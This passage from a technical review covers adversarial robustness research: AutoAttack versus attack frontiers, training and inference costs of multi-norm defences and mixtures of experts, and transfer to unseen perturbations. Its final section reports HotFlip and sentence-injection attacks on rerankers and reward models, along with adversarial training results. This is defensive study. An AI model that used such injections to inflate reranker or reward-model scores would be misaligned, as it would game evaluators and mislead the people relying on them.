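Using AutoAttack with the same budgets removes most of the differences between tests, but AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples. *Adversarial Frontiers* measures how many it misses by running minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If one attack breaks an image with an ℓ2 change of 0.62 and another with a change of 0.48, only the second proves that the image fails at ε2 = 0.5. For each image, the paper takes the smallest distance that any attack in a large pool finds. These distances give a curve of accuracy against budget, which the paper calls the attack frontier.

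The paper scores an attack by how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

$$\text{AOI} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - A_{\text{frontier}}}.$$

Here ρ(0) is the model's clean accuracy, ε_min is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, and each A is the area under a curve up to that budget. An attack whose curve matches the frontier scores 1. For a model with 80% clean accuracy and a frontier that reaches zero at a budget of 2, ρ(0) × ε_min is 1.6. If the area is 0.6 under the frontier and 0.7 under the attack's curve, the score is (1.6 − 0.7)/(1.6 − 0.6) = 0.9.

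A greedy search then assembles small ensembles of attacks that score well within a fixed number of queries, where a query is one forward or backward run of the model. The paper tested these ensembles on 13 defences not used to choose them. Under ℓ2, an ensemble with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566 queries, on 12 of the 13 defences. Under ℓ1, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on eight defences with 4,000 queries and on all 13 with 12,000. Under ℓ∞, they did so on at most ten.

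AutoAttack is therefore a good test, but it somewhat overestimates robustness, most consistently under ℓ1, where multi-norm training loses the most accuracy. The scores compare whole curves, so they don't measure how many points any figure at ε1 = 12 would fall. The frontier is also only as strong as the attacks in its pool. A modest correction could erase a lead of less than a point, like RAMP's over MAX, but the gap of about four points between MAX and AVG is more likely to hold.

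Robustness rankings can change substantially with the perturbation budget, even when the attacks are strong. When *Adversarial Frontiers* changed the budget from the RobustBench value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places under ℓ2. On ImageNet, all ten models shifted by at least two places under ℓ∞.

### Training time

The number of attack steps largely determines how much computation training takes. Each attack step requires one forward and backward pass through the network, as does each weight update. With ten-step attacks, SAT and E-AT run one attack per image and need 11 forward and backward passes. MAX runs three attacks and needs 31, which is 2.8 times as many. The measured times per epoch for a ResNet-18 have the same ratio, and RAMP, which runs two attacks, takes about twice as long as E-AT.

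The hours below are the time per epoch reported in *RAMP*, measured on a single A100 processor, multiplied by the number of epochs. The fine-tuning rows exclude the time spent training the specialist.

| Network | Epochs | E-AT | RAMP | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, from random weights | 80 | 1.7 h | 3.5 h | 4.9 h |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10, from random weights | 30 | 2.8 h | 5.5 h | 8.7 h |
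| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16, fine-tuned | 3 | 2.9 h | 6.0 h | 8.6 h |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 1 | 4.3 h | 9.7 h | 11.6 h |
| ImageNet, XCiT-S, fine-tuned | 1 | 10.6 h | 22.6 h | 28.2 h |

For a ResNet-18, the 3.2 extra hours that MAX takes buy 1.6 points of union accuracy over E-AT.

Fine-tuning saves more computation as the number of perturbation types grows. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) train a network for 100 epochs, then for ten more when a new attack appears. With four known attacks of ten steps each, retraining with MAX would take 41 passes per image in each of 100 epochs. Fine-tuning on one randomly chosen attack per batch takes 11 passes per image in each of ten epochs, or about 1/37 as many passes in total.

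Mixtures need several rounds of training. MoRE needs one for each expert and another for the gate. On CIFAR-100, Robust CurveMoE takes 150 epochs for each of its two specialists, 50 for the curve and 50 for the mixture, or 400 in total. It takes 100 epochs in total on ImageNet-100, where it starts from pre-trained networks.

Zhang and Wang cut the curve's training time by 36% by updating only 30% of its weights. Updating 50% saves 35%, so freezing more weights saves little extra time, presumably because the attack still has to run through the whole network. The saving also applies to only 50 of the 400 epochs. They report 14.6 hours of training on CIFAR-100 with three expert layers and 35.5 hours with seven, but don't specify which stages this includes. The specialists and the curve don't depend on the number of expert layers, so the final stage must take at least 20.9 hours with seven.

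### Storage and inference

The table gives each system's storage and computing time per image as multiples of what one ordinary network of the kind used to build the system needs. The two multiples can differ widely for the same system.

| System | Parameters stored | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| Any single network, including fine-tuned ones | 1 | 1 |
| PROTECTOR, three specialists | 3, plus the type classifier | 1, plus the type classifier |
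| MoRE, five experts and a gate | 6 | 6 |
| MoRE, nine experts and a gate | 10 | 10 |
| Three generated specialists (Gong and colleagues) | 0.2 | 3 |
| Robust CurveMoE, ViT-Tiny, three expert layers | about 1.5 | about 1 |

The last row is an estimate from the standard dimensions of ViT-Tiny, in which each fully connected block has about 296,000 parameters. Keeping four versions of three blocks adds nine blocks, or 2.7 million parameters, to a network of about 5.5 million. Five expert layers, the most accurate setting, would raise storage to about 1.8 times the original, while four complete experts would need four times the original. Only one version of each block runs per image, so the only added computation is in the small routers.

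Sharing layers saves less if the expert layers are large. The biggest convolutions in a WideResNet-28-10 have 3.7 million weights each. If the three expert layers were this size, the nine copies would add 33 million parameters to a network of 36.5 million. Low-rank experts like those in *RoME* are much smaller. But their gate weights depend on the image, so the system can't merge the experts permanently into the backbone and has to compute them for each image.

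### Do mixtures beat a dense network of equal size?

A dense network uses all its weights for every image. If a mixture beats a smaller dense network, the gain may come from the extra weights rather than from routing. Separating these effects requires comparing the mixture with one dense network that has the same number of parameters and another that uses the same computation per image. No published study appears to have made either comparison for several norms at once.

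An indirect comparison with the fine-tuning experiments in *RAMP* doesn't favour *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)*. Those experiments include the budgets that MoRE uses, ε2 = 1.0 and ε∞ = 8/255, on the same dataset and with nearly the same network.

| System | ResNet-18s stored | Test | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRE, five experts | 6 | PGD | 81.75% | 48.75% | 41.95% |
| E-AT, fine-tuned | 1 | AutoAttack | 82.3% | 49.0% | 41.0% |
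| RAMP, fine-tuned | 1 | AutoAttack | 81.4% | 47.8% | 45.6% |

The single E-AT and RAMP networks each roughly match MoRE with a sixth of the parameters and under a stronger test, so MoRE's extra computation brings no visible gain in accuracy on these norms. E-AT and RAMP also score 51.6% and 47.1%, respectively, under ℓ1 attacks, for which MoRE has no expert. However, the results come from different laboratories, and the mixture dates from 2021, before the training methods it is compared with. Better-trained experts might restore an advantage.

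Extra capacity could explain Robust CurveMoE's lead on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, which is 2.4 points. The only evidence for this is how much accuracy larger models have gained in other work. In Croce and Hein's experiments, moving from a ResNet-18 to a WideResNet-28-10 raised union accuracy by 3.0 to 5.3 points, depending on the method, though the training schedule also changed.

Larger networks don't always do better, however. Dai and colleagues trained four ResNets against LPIPS attacks and found that the two smaller ones, with 18 and 34 layers, generally had higher clean accuracy and higher competitiveness ratios than the two with 50 and 101 layers. In the *RAMP* experiments with extra training data, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 53.3% union accuracy, compared with 52.9% for a WideResNet-28-10, but took five times as long to train per epoch.

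Mixtures have a better record at equal or lower computation when only one norm matters. *Robust Mixture of Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* reports its gain of 1 to 4 points over a dense network while cutting inference computation by more than half. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, replace selected blocks or convolutions of a ResNet with sparse expert layers to add capacity without increasing inference computation. Neither result settles the multi-norm case, where the router also has to send different attacks to different experts.

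## Does the robustness extend to perturbations not used in training?

Robustness to one ℓp norm carries over to some untrained perturbation types but almost disappears under others. In a 2025 study of fine-tuning against new attacks, Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks alone. Its accuracy was 69.7% under ℓ2 attacks, 44.94% under attacks that shift the image's colours, 28.41% under ℓ∞ attacks and 2.08% under attacks that bend the image slightly.

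### Warping and recolouring

The bending attack is StAdv, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2018. It gives each pixel of the new picture a small displacement. The pixel takes its value from the displaced point in the original, or from an interpolation of the neighbouring pixels if that point falls between them. The attacker uses gradients to find the displacements that raise the loss most.

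Like a slight rotation, a small warp can be very large in every ℓp norm. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture is black on the left and white on the right, and the attacker moves the boundary by half a pixel. One pixel in each of the 32 rows turns mid-grey, so 96 values change by 0.5. The ℓ∞ size is 0.5, the ℓ2 size is 4.9 and the ℓ1 size is 48, all far over the usual budgets. Enlarging the balls doesn't help, because an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 would include the moved boundary but also let the attacker turn any picture into uniform grey.

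The recolouring attack, ReColorAdv (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019), applies one function to all the colours in a picture, so pixels that start with the same colour end with the same colour. Brightening every value by 0.06 produces a change with an ℓ∞ size of 0.06, about twice the usual budget, and an ℓ2 size of 3.3. A recolouring attack cannot produce most ℓ∞ noise, because such noise changes identical pixels in different ways.

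In *TaFD*, Xie, He and Fang (2026) describe the same difference in terms of spatial frequency, or how quickly a pattern varies across the picture. The ℓp perturbations they examined had most of their energy in fine detail, while a colour attack called ACE made gradual shifts across the whole picture.

### Training on a new type can weaken an old one

The obvious remedy is to add the new perturbation type to the training. Dai and colleagues did this with MAX, training a network from random weights against ℓ2 and StAdv. The table compares this network with the ℓ2 network and with two versions of a penalty explained below. The last column shows how many images are still classified correctly under all four attacks.

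| Training | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Recolouring | StAdv | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 91.17% | 69.70% | 28.41% | 44.94% | 2.08% | 1.24% |
| ℓ2 and StAdv, MAX | 86.18% | 58.65% | 11.21% | 43.07% | 57.21% | 11.03% |
| ℓ2, penalty on class scores | 89.43% | 69.84% | 34.00% | 65.46% | 48.23% | 31.27% |
| ℓ2, penalty on features | 83.70% | 63.10% | 31.60% | 62.53% | 26.57% | 20.16% |

MAX training raised accuracy under StAdv to 57.21% but cut accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 28.41% to 11.21%. Neither network had trained on ℓ∞ attacks. A defender who tested only the two attack types used in training would measure a union accuracy of 51.72% and miss the drop. Tramèr and Boneh's theorem on rotations and translations gives some reason to expect a conflict between ℓ∞ and spatial changes, though it concerns an artificial task.

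Xie and colleagues derive a conflict between resisting colour changes and resisting ℓ2 noise from the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. They assume that this gradient must have some minimum component along a direction that matters for the task. Suppose an image has two values, and the gradient's dot product with the task direction (3, 4) must be at least 20. The shortest such gradient is (2.4, 3.2), with length 4. If a colour shift changes only the first value, a network that ignores colour shifts needs a gradient whose first entry is zero. The shortest one is then (0, 5), with length 5. A small ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can then raise the loss by 5ε instead of 4ε, so resisting colour shifts makes the network more sensitive to ℓ2 noise.

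This analysis covers only very small changes, but Xie and colleagues found a similar pattern with full-sized attacks on CIFAR-100. *RAMP* scored 25.5% under ℓ∞ attacks and 2.9% under ACE. The generated-noise method of Madaan and colleagues had the opposite weakness, scoring 4.7% under ℓ∞ attacks and 30.3% under ACE.

### Limiting how far the class scores move

Dai and colleagues' penalty, adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, doesn't require the defender to know the new attack. It adds a term to the training loss:

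$$\lambda\cdot\operatorname{mean}_i\, d_A(x_i), \qquad d_A(x)=\max_{z\in A(x)}\|s(z)-s(x)\|_2 .$$

Here s(x) is the list of raw class scores, A(x) contains the versions of image x that the known attack can produce, and the mean runs over the training images. The penalty grows with how far the attack can move the scores, whether or not the prediction changes. The "ℓ2" in its name refers to distance between scores, so the penalty works with any perturbation type. The feature version measures the same distance before the final linear layer.

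The motive comes from a bound on the difference between a network's losses under two attacks, which may make quite different kinds of change. With high probability over a sample of n images,

$$\mathcal L_1-\mathcal L_2\le M_1\,(\bar d_1+\bar d_2)+D,$$

where d̄₁ and d̄₂ are the sample averages of the distance d for the two attacks, M₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as n grows. The proof uses the triangle inequality: the scores under the two attacks can't be further apart than the sum of their distances from the clean scores.

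Suppose a picture of a cat has scores of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". An ℓ2 attack changes them to 3 and 2, a distance of 1.41 from the original scores, and StAdv changes them to 1 and 4, a distance of 4.24. The cross-entropy losses are 0.31 and 3.05, a difference of 2.74. M₁ is √2 for cross-entropy, which gives a limit of 8.0 on this difference before the sampling error, so the bound holds but is loose.

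More importantly, one of the two distances in the bound depends on an attack that the defender doesn't know. Penalising movement under ℓ2 attacks reduces the other distance, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the StAdv distance will shrink with it. The theorem also assumes a loss that changes gradually with the scores, so it doesn't directly bound differences in accuracy, which changes in jumps.

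The evidence that the penalty helps is therefore experimental. With λ = 1, the penalty raised accuracy over all four types from 1.24% to 31.27%, lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points, and left accuracy under ℓ2 attacks unchanged. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it raised accuracy over all four types from 3.16% to 18.01% and lowered clean accuracy by half a point.

The ℓp figures come from the full AutoAttack, but the StAdv and recolouring figures come from gradient attacks with 20 steps, so those two are less certain. They also vary a lot between experiments. A network trained against ℓ2 had 17.44% accuracy under StAdv with λ = 0.5 and 48.23% with λ = 1, and a defender can't tune λ on an unknown attack. Two networks trained against ℓ∞ without the penalty, apparently in the same way, scored 14.87% and 6.34%.

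### Adding attacks one after another

When somebody discovers a new attack, the defender can fine-tune the deployed network. Dai and colleagues set two limits on the loss for this situation, a looser one for a grace period after the discovery and a stricter one for once the defender has had time to respond. A good initial network helps meet the first limit, and quick fine-tuning that preserves earlier robustness helps meet the second.

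Dai and colleagues use the penalty both in the initial training and in the short fine-tuning after each discovery, which also replays the old attacks. For each batch, they select one known attack with the error-based rule from E-AT and compute the penalty for that attack. They extend the rule to handle any number of attack types.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, the defender first knows only ℓ2 attacks and then learns of StAdv, ℓ∞ attacks and recolouring, in that order. The table gives accuracy over all four types after each stage, including those the defender doesn't know yet.

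| Fine-tuning | ℓ2 only | StAdv added | ℓ∞ added | Recolouring added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 1.24% | 5.87% | 7.74% | 2.49% |
| Newest attack only, with penalty | 31.27% | 21.14% | 36.62% | 19.20% |
| Replay | 1.24% | 13.80% | 28.63% | 29.44% |
| Replay, with penalty | 31.27% | 15.29% | 35.52% | 34.92% |
| MAX over known attacks | 1.24% | 12.36% | 34.83% | 36.02% |

As with ℓp norms, fine-tuning on the newest attack alone overwrites earlier robustness. Without the penalty, training the network against ℓ∞ attacks reduced its accuracy under StAdv from 54.5% to 11.17%. With the penalty, accuracy fell by 14 points, but the last round of training, on recolouring, still greatly reduced earlier robustness, so replay matters too.

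The second column shows a less expected problem, which is that learning one attack can weaken the network against another that the defender hasn't discovered. In the regularised network with replay, learning StAdv made the network more robust to the known attacks but roughly halved accuracy over all four types, from 31.27% to 15.29%, because accuracy against the undiscovered ℓ∞ attack fell from 34.00% to 15.36%. After all three updates, accuracy over the four types was only 3.7 points higher than before the first.

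MAX fine-tuning without the penalty ends slightly higher, at 36.02%, and takes almost the same total training time (26.8 hours compared with 26.9). The regularised network has 4.0 points more clean accuracy and much better protection before the first update. Training from random weights with MAX on all four types reached 37.44%, but took 61.1 hours.

The penalty's benefit also depends on the dataset and the order in which attacks are discovered. When the sequence starts with ℓ∞ attacks, the penalty raised the final replay result by only one point, to 38.24%, while MAX fine-tuning reached 41.48%. The gains were generally smaller on ImageNette, and on CIFAR-100 the penalty generally didn't improve fine-tuning.

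### Earlier defences against unforeseen attacks

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2021, tries to cover unknown attacks by training on a broader perturbation type. Its attacker may make any change within a budget under LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. LPIPS compares the features a neural network computes for two pictures, and it matches human judgements better than ℓp distances do. A slight bend or colour shift can therefore be small under LPIPS even when it is large in every ℓp norm.

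Dai and colleagues later concluded, citing the *MultiRobustBench* results, that defences designed for unforeseen attacks, including perceptual training, don't reach high robustness across attacks. They argue that such a network, if never updated, would have a much higher loss on known attacks than one that was updated.

Variation regularisation (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) is the direct predecessor of the score penalty. It penalises the largest distance between the scores of any two attacked versions of an image, while the newer penalty uses the largest distance from the clean image's scores. The older penalty is always between one and two times the newer one. For example, if the attack can move the scores by at most 3 from their clean values, two attacked versions can be at most 6 apart. The theory behind the 2022 method assumed that the unknown attack could make every change the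 known one could, and more. The 2025 bound doesn't need this assumption, which would fail for ℓ2 and StAdv.

In 2019, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark with a wider range of attacks for testing such methods. Its eight core attacks add or distort patterns such as snow, wood grain and kaleidoscope shapes, and the attacker optimises each pattern against the network. Dai and colleagues added ℓ2, ℓ∞, StAdv and recolouring attacks to these eight and tested networks trained against ℓ2 alone. The average and union columns cover all twelve attacks.

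| Added to ℓ2 training | Clean | StAdv | Snow | Glitch | Average | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.08% | 0.79% | 24.59% | 80.30% | 44.25% | 0.10% |
| Variation regularisation | 89.99% | 13.41% | 29.09% | 80.07% | 48.94% | 5.40% |
| Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation | 89.57% | 17.44% | 28.71% | 79.66% | 48.92% | 5.94% |
| Penalty on random noise | 88.34% | 26.22% | 26.67% | 77.60% | 49.16% | 6.23% |

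The 2022 and 2025 penalties perform about equally here, as expected from their close mathematical relation. The noise version uses uniform random noise instead of the attack in the penalty, which takes less compute. It has the highest union accuracy of the four, but it lowered accuracy under the trained ℓ2 attack by 3.4 points. Noise penalties also usually reduced union accuracy when Dai and colleagues used them during fine-tuning.

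All three penalties leave union accuracy near 6%, so an attacker who can choose among the twelve types would still cause almost every image to be misclassified. Average accuracy is much higher because it includes attacks such as glitch, which a network trained only against ℓ2 already withstands on 80.30% of images.

### When the router has no matching expert

A top-1 router trained to recognise ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks sends a warped image to the specialist for whichever of those types scores highest. Soft routing can't add a kind of robustness that none of the experts has.

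Dai and colleagues' networks give a rough idea of how much routing can help against an unseen attack. Their ℓ2 and ℓ∞ specialists withstood StAdv on 2.08% and 14.87% of images, respectively. If a router kept the same choice for each image under attack, a mixture of the two could withstand StAdv on at most 17.0% of images, even if it always chose the better specialist. The single ℓ2 network with the score penalty withstood it on 48.23%. For unseen perturbation types, regularising the experts may therefore matter more than improving the router.

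Xie and colleagues' defence groups the known attacks by the frequency spectra of their perturbations and trains a small classifier to recognise the groups. For each image, the classifier's prediction selects a set of frequency filters and a matching expert. On CIFAR-100, the system scored 13.6% under ℓ∞ attacks and 37.4% under ACE. These scores are more balanced than *RAMP*'s, but the ℓ∞ score is 11.9 points lower.

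Grouping attacks by spectrum might help with an unknown attack whose spectrum resembles a known one. However, Xie and colleagues show a clear separation between the perturbations themselves, whereas a deployed classifier receives only the altered image. An attacker could also try to imitate another group's spectrum.

There is little direct evidence that the robustness of mixtures extends to unseen perturbations. *RoME* claims a gain against unseen threats, but its abstract doesn't name them. The shared backbone could explain such a gain, because every image passes through features trained against all the known perturbation types, whichever low-rank experts the gate selects. Zhang and Wang tested Robust CurveMoE only on the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks used in its training, and *MoRE* handled fog and snow by adding experts for them.

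### Inserted sentences in text

The same gap between attacks used in training and attacks that were not appears in language models. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied three kinds of model that score text. Retrievers find passages relevant to a search query, rerankers order those passages, and reward models rate a chatbot's answers.

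One group of attacks edits the existing text. HotFlip, for example, uses gradients to choose which tokens (words or pieces of words) to replace to raise the score. Content injection inserts new text, such as an unrelated sentence. A sentence injection succeeds if it raises the score of a good passage or answer, since irrelevant text should never do that. For most attacks, training penalised the model whenever the altered text scored higher than the original.

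The table shows the results for rerankers. Each HotFlip attack could make up to 512 edits, and a failed attack counts as 512 edits in the average.

| Training | HotFlip success | Average edits | Sentence injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 97.9% | 61.8 | 21.1% |
| Simple character and word edits | 95.2% | 106 | 23.0% |
| HotFlip | 88.3% | 178 | 21.8% |
| PGD on token embeddings | 97.6% | 76.2 | 20.1% |
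| Injection | 100% | 52.4 | 0.20% |
| Combined | 94.5% | 151 | 0.32% |

HotFlip training nearly tripled the number of edits that a HotFlip attack needed, but sentence injection worked as well as before. Injection training almost eliminated successful injections but made HotFlip attacks slightly easier. Robustness transferred better in reward models, where injection training raised the average number of edits a HotFlip attack needed from 93.8 to 142.

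In rerankers, combined training kept most of both gains, and average ranking quality rose from 61.5 to 62.4. The image classifiers in this section lost clean accuracy when they were trained against more perturbation types, so how much broader training hurts performance evidently depends on the task. However, 94.5% of HotFlip attacks on the reranker with combined training succeeded when the attacker could make enough edits.
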